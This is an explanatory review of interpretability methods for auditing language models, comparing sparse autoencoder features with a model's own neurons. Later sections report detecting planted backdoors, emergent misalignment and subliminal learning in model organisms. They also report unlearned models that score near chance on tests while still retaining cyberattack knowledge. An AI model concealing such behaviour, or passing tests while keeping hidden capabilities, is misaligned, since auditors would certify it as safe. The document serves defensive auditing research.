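An auditor who read only the labels would count these as two units, one for each grammatical context, although they push the model's output in much the same direction. To check for absorption, an auditor has to look for more specific features that fire in place of a general one, while to check for sharding, the auditor should look for features with similar directions and add up their contributions before judging how much any of them matters. Among pairs with similar directions, about 22% fired in largely separate places, and in another 15% one feature's activations fell largely within the other's, a pattern compatible with absorption.

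Zhang and Wang's "atomic" units are atomic only relative to a set of concepts someone has chosen. If the chosen concepts include "animal" but not "dog", a feature for dogs is unnecessary detail, but if they include both, the dictionary needs a feature for each. The framework can show that a dictionary fits a chosen level of detail poorly, but it doesn't identify which level the model itself uses.

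### Concepts that a smaller dictionary misses

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving features from one SAE to another, which they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

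Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the team sorted features by similarity. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were below 0.7 when compared with the smallest SAE. For example, the larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. When the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger SAE.

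Some of the smaller SAE's error therefore came from particular missing concepts rather than general imprecision, which is another reason for auditors to look at the error on individual tokens.

Adding more features helps, but with diminishing returns. As the GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 features, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling lowered it by only about 6%. The experiments don't establish a size at which a dictionary becomes complete. Rare concepts are the most likely to stay missing because they hardly affect the average loss.

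### The structure of the remaining error

Researchers call what an SAE leaves out, its reconstruction error, "dark matter". In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error, and that large SAEs mostly struggled with the same passages as small ones. Both results suggest that much of the error has structure and that an auditor can't safely ignore it as random noise. Part of it could come from features that a larger dictionary would learn, but some may have a form that no list of separate directions captures well.

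Some of the units a model uses may have more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. In GPT-2, a group of SAE features jointly reproduces this circle. The model's unit might then be the whole circle, which no single feature in the group represents.

Suppose a model stores hue as a point on a circle of radius one, and an SAE can use only one feature at a time to reconstruct it. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed hue is 22.5 degrees from the nearest one, and the reconstruction misses about 15% of its squared length. The worst case falls to about 4% with 16 directions and about 1% with 32. Larger dictionaries keep splitting the hues more finely, and no number of directions is the correct one, so finding eight hue features doesn't show that the model distinguishes only eight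 colours.

Nelson and colleagues similarly describe SAEs in general as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches. If this picture is right, some feature splitting happens because the SAE is covering a smooth shape with smaller and smaller pieces. The pieces can still be useful for monitoring, as the degree marks on a thermometer are, but the divisions between them don't correspond to divisions in the shape itself.

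### Do the features describe the model or the text?

Even a repeatable feature with an accurate label might reflect the text more than what the model has learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights. Automated labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features of trained models, and other standard measures of SAE quality were broadly similar.

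Even an untrained transformer gives each word its own starting vector, so "dog" has a different direction from "cat". The random layers scramble these vectors, but inputs that started out similar often stay similar. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on "dog", and a language model can label it correctly. The label describes a regularity in the input, since the untrained model has learned nothing about dogs.

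Heap and colleagues showed that a good label score doesn't require a trained model. The random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that good scores don't require a fully trained SAE either.

The features of trained models may still be meaningful despite these two results. A random transformer has directions for words, but there is no reason to expect it to have one like Claude's feature for programming errors, which doesn't respond to spelling mistakes in prose. Features that depend on learned knowledge and change the model's behaviour in the expected way are better evidence of something inside the model. An auditor could also run the same labelling procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If "deception" features also appeared there, they would probably be responding to vocabulary.

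### Does an auditor need the correct set?

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest that researchers either look for them with other methods or choose a dictionary size that suits the task. They offer no rule for choosing the size, so an auditor has to try several. Their experiments covered only two models and no very large SAEs.

Nelson and colleagues set a higher standard, calling repeatability a "bare minimum" for research that aims to uncover a model's true mechanism, since two SAEs that reveal different mechanisms can't both be correct. This is right if both SAEs are taken to show which parts the model uses. But two SAEs can also describe the same state in different ways. For example, a picture of a blue square can be described as containing something blue and something square, or as containing a blue square. Both descriptions are true, but neither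 alone establishes how the model processes the picture.

The right level of detail may depend on what later layers do with the activation. If the model has to name the colour, the relevant unit is "blue", because the same direction should matter for blue circles and blue triangles. If the model gives a special response only to blue squares, the combination may be the better unit. An auditor can test this by removing the "blue" direction and checking whether the model also makes mistakes about the colours of other shapes.

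The same applies to deception. An auditor who wants to monitor millions of conversations needs a broad unit with few misses, possibly the sum of one general feature and the specific ones that have absorbed its cases. An auditor who wants to know why a model lied about a particular bank transfer may need a feature so narrow that only a large dictionary includes it. The two auditors could use different dictionaries and both be right about the effects they measure, but they would lose a common list of units to check against each other. One attraction of using the model's own neurons is that they provide such a list without anyone having to train a dictionary.

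## Are a model's own neurons the better units?

One clear advantage of neurons over SAE features is that every auditor who opens the same model finds the same neurons. They also seem to be much easier to interpret than researchers thought when they turned to SAEs. But their labels can also be wrong, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could understand a large model one neuron at a time.

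### Units that come with the model

A neuron is part of the model, so an auditor doesn't have to train anything to get one, and no reconstruction error comes with it. Its effect on the residual stream is also simple. In Llama, Qwen and many other current models, each neuron compares the MLP's input x with two vectors, g and u, and computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so g acts as a gate. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a vector fixed after training.

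If g · x is 4 and u · x is −2, then a is about −7.9, and the neuron pushes the stream strongly opposite to w. If g · x is −4 instead, the gate is nearly shut and a is only 0.14. Since a can have either sign, a neuron has two sides, or poles, which can stand for different things.

The residual stream has no preferred axes, since rotating it along with the weights doesn't change the model's output. A layer's neurons do have preferred axes, because their nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The network's output therefore depends on which axes its neurons use.

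Auditors can already look up a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, published in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. But neurons account only for what the MLPs write to the residual stream. Attention writes to it too, so even perfect descriptions of every neuron would leave out part of what an activation contains.

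### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the entries of the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. The output is in the same space as the residual stream, so it has no preferred axes either.

The team compared kinds of unit by how many it takes to explain a task. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The verb is harder to choose after "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. For each of four such sentence patterns, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit in Llama 3.1 8B affects the choice. They kept the highest-ranked units as the circuit, the part of the model that is supposed to do the task, and tested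 it on 40 new pairs.

To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average value. They then measured m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no circuit) ÷ (m of the full model − m with no circuit)

If m is 5 for the full model, 1 when every unit has its average value, and 4.6 when only the circuit works normally, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, replacing only the circuit. Replacing a good circuit leaves hardly any preference for the correct verb.

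Circuits built from the model's own neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. Circuits built from SAE features were still somewhat smaller when units were ranked with the usual method, Integrated Gradients, but not when they were ranked with RelP. Integrated Gradients averages gradients at several steps between two versions of a sentence and can be noisy in deep models. RelP uses a single gradient, which it calculates as if the model's nonlinear operations were linear around that particular input. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, which were still run on the unmodified model.

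The comparison may have used poor SAEs. They came from the LlamaScope collection, and Cho and colleagues found that removing one of its single-word features usually barely changed the word's rank. But Arora and colleagues report that tests on two Gemma 2 models with Google's SAEs support the same conclusion.

A small circuit also isn't necessarily readable. The team's other task, which is more informative about readability, requires the model to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. So in at least this case, an auditor could have read a step of the reasoning from the neurons and then tested it.

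### The cat and car neuron

Nick Cammarata helped convince the field that neurons are hard to interpret. He co-wrote a 2020 paper about a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model Google built in 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On 15 October 2026, he withdrew the conclusion he had drawn from that neuron in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study neurons directly.

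Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

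A person can find something in common between almost any two things after seeing them, so the new label has to predict which other images make the neuron fire. It seems to, since Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Even with the right label, though, an auditor who sees this neuron fire has to check other neurons to tell whether the picture contains a car.

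A second famous example seemed to show a car feature spreading into several unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had looked even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the model's architecture. He trained versions with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. When he varied the size by a factor of 300, small models had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large models had separate neurons for particular kinds. If small networks used superposition to save space, their neurons should instead have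 combined cars with unrelated things.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes neurons with several meanings to recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing gradually comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might well call it polysemantic.

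A chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two meanings, so the explanation needs more support than the fact that each step makes sense. We could better judge how much it explains by having people rate chains between the meanings of real neurons, mixed with chains between randomly paired meanings. Watching a neuron during training also gives stronger evidence than inventing a chain afterwards, and Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons develop.

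Some older evidence from the same image model points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the model's early layers and reports additional curve detectors that had not been found among individual neurons. It also reports SAE features that split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. The additional curve detectors may not require superposition. If one neuron responds most to curves at 0 degrees and another to curves at 45, a curve at 20 degrees could activate both, and an SAE could give that angle its own feature. The split neurons are harder to reconcile with the claim that the network's neurons were already clean units.

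Interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim likes recursive generalization as a pattern but doubts the case against superposition, because many of Cammarata's experiments compress a layer severely, sometimes to ten neurons, and superposition works well only with many dimensions. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.32 in 10 dimensions and 0.014 in 5,000, so unrelated concepts interfere far more in a tiny layer. The objection is good, although Elhage and colleagues' toy network did put five very rare features into two dimensions. Finding no superposition in ten neurons is therefore some evidence against it, but not much evidence about a layer with thousands of neurons.

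### From 1.7% to 90%

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The essay contrasts these estimates with a 2023 result from the project he had started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

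The 1.7% and 90% figures come from audits of different models, with different tools and standards, so they aren't directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison. Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, the model studied in the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning.

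With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The standard for classifying them matters much more. The essay defines its categories by judgement, and Cammarata says the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one auditor could count as a single job and another as three. Cammarata advises readers to treat any single score as a rough guide.

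Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay is too loose about what it counts as monosemantic, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling the essay "fine" while people outside the field celebrated it.

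Goodfire presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the company benefits if interpretability looks tractable. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the Qwen audit. Researchers could repeat it fairly easily by publishing a random sample of neurons with their labels and having several people rate them separately. If the raters disagreed about what counts as one job, the 90% figure would mean little.

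### Do weak activations matter?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion paper published on 10 November, studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a co-author and all the authors work at Goodfire, so the paper adds evidence but is not an independent check.

To address the worry about weak activations, the team set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when they were in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range. If that is right, a label that fits only strong activations still covers most of the neuron's effect on ordinary text.

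However, rare behaviour, such as a response to a backdoor trigger, has little effect on average loss. Anyone using neurons to look for hidden faults would need to repeat the ablation on models with known faults and check whether the faults remain.

The team also grouped a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons drive them and which later neurons they affect. Most neurons had either a single group or one group with nearly all the causal influence. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role related to tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", which is a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests.

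Agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict which passages activate each neuron. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the non-activating passages were random text, so the test is as lenient as it is for SAE labels.

The team also ran a harder test of whether a description could stand in for its neuron. They removed the neuron, used the description to predict how strongly it would have fired on each token, and put the predicted values in its place. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. That is impressive for a few words of text, and the test measures a description by its effect on the model. But about a quarter of the repairable damage remained, even though strong activations are where neurons are easiest to describe.

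### Labels for what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that many neurons looked incoherent because researchers labelled them by what activates them and ignored what they contribute to the output.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the fourth Gospel's author. Judged only by the subjects of these texts, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic. The description from Choi and colleagues' method doesn't mention John. A researcher who read only the direction w would also miss the connection, because the neuron promotes "John" through its negative pole, the opposite of w.

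Shone and Dunlap read what neurons write with the J-lens, which shows the words a direction tends to bring about. Because w is fixed, a neuron that mixed two unrelated concepts would often have to write both whenever it fired. They found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. This is some of the best evidence against arbitrary mixing because it is based on neurons' effects and not just their labels. But the J-lens only recognises concepts that correspond to single tokens, and a neuron could also write something the lens doesn't show.

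They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. An auditor could therefore compare neurons from different layers without first translating between the layers.

Facts were spread over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, though the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. Removing one suspicious neuron will therefore often change nothing, as can happen with one of several overlapping SAE features, so an auditor has to find and remove the group.

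### Detection, steering and hidden behaviour

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their activating passages, descriptions and J-lens readings, so there was no need to train a detector or collect labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits the earlier comparisons between probes and SAE features. An auditor with good labelled examples should still train a probe, but neurons are a reasonable choice for an auditor with only a description of the problem.

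The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, whereas SAE features chosen by their labels had steered badly in *AxBench*. Selection may explain part of the difference, because Shone and Dunlap considered a neuron's output, while automated SAE labels mostly describe the inputs that activate a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from SAE features by choosing them differently. Better selection might therefore help both kinds of unit, and the steering result alone doesn't show that neurons are better.

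Neurons have a more distinctive advantage when an auditor compares a fine-tuned model with its base version. Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps every neuron in its place, so neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of one version corresponds to neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the other. The auditor doesn't need to match two sparse autoencoder dictionaries or train a crosscoder, which could introduce false differences.

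Shone and Dunlap applied this to model organisms of backdoors, emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and built auditing methods that find the hidden behaviour from the weights. Working from weights could be a big advantage with a backdoor, because a method that reads activations may detect nothing unusual until someone happens to enter the trigger.

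Still, the comparison requires the base model, which an outside auditor may not have. Natural faults may also be harder to find this way than these behaviours, which researchers planted by fine-tuning. *AuditBench* would be a good next test, since its 56 targets share one known base model and other tools already have scores on it.

The post also examines unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that had undergone unlearning, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The models scored close to chance on the normal test. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of the 23 still assigned the highest probability to the correct answer's text on most of the questions the original model had got right.

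That discovery came from the models' outputs alone, but the neurons helped to explain it. In the models that scored best at forgetting, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text than before and added noise that disrupted the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. An auditor who trusted the test score would have certified these models as safe. The study didn't measure whether they could help anyone carry out an attack.

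### Readable parts and the whole model

Nanda's broader objection would apply even if every neuron had a perfect label. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. To take a far-fetched example, a neuron that detects pointy things and another that detects socks might each look harmless, but firing together they could help carry out a plot for world domination. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and nobody could check what every pair does.

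Heimersheim expects the same problem for a different reason. Language models seem to perform more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. He doesn't think neurons with one meaning each could perform that many, so he expects computations to be spread across neurons and still considers superposition more likely than not. He also worries that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it does. He wrote this before the companion paper, which he said might change his mind.

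Combinations of neurons partly answer his first point. The "John" neuron contributes to two facts without mixing unrelated outputs, and billions of pairs of neurons can distinguish far more facts than there are neurons. But the more a model relies on combinations, the stronger Nanda's objection becomes, because the important information is then in how neurons work together. Legible neurons would help an auditor follow a circuit for a particular behaviour, but they wouldn't give the auditor a list of everything the model might do.

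### What becomes of SAE features?

If Cammarata is right about superposition, SAEs lose much of their original justification, because researchers built them to separate concepts that neurons supposedly mix. SAE features could still be useful as summaries. A behaviour such as deception probably involves many neurons, and an auditor monitoring millions of conversations would rather follow one number than hundreds.

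Templeton and colleagues' finding that SAE features are more interpretable than neurons is also worth re-examining, because their comparison scored explanations by how well they predict a unit's activations, which would undervalue neurons like the one for "John". A fairer test would label both kinds of unit by their inputs and outputs, then give each set to auditors who don't know what is wrong with the model. Until someone runs that test, auditors have good reason to try neurons, but not to abandon an SAE that already works.

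Auditors can also use neurons and SAE features to check each other. If an SAE feature has direction d, a neuron with activation a and output vector w contributes a × (w · d) to the activation along that direction. For example, if a = 5 and w · d = 0.4, the contribution is 2. An auditor can therefore list the neurons that push the model towards a "deception" feature in a given answer, and see how much of the activation along that direction comes from attention instead. A second auditor with a different dictionary can do the same for the closest feature there. If the same neurons appear in both lists, the auditors have probably found the same thing, even if their features have different labels.
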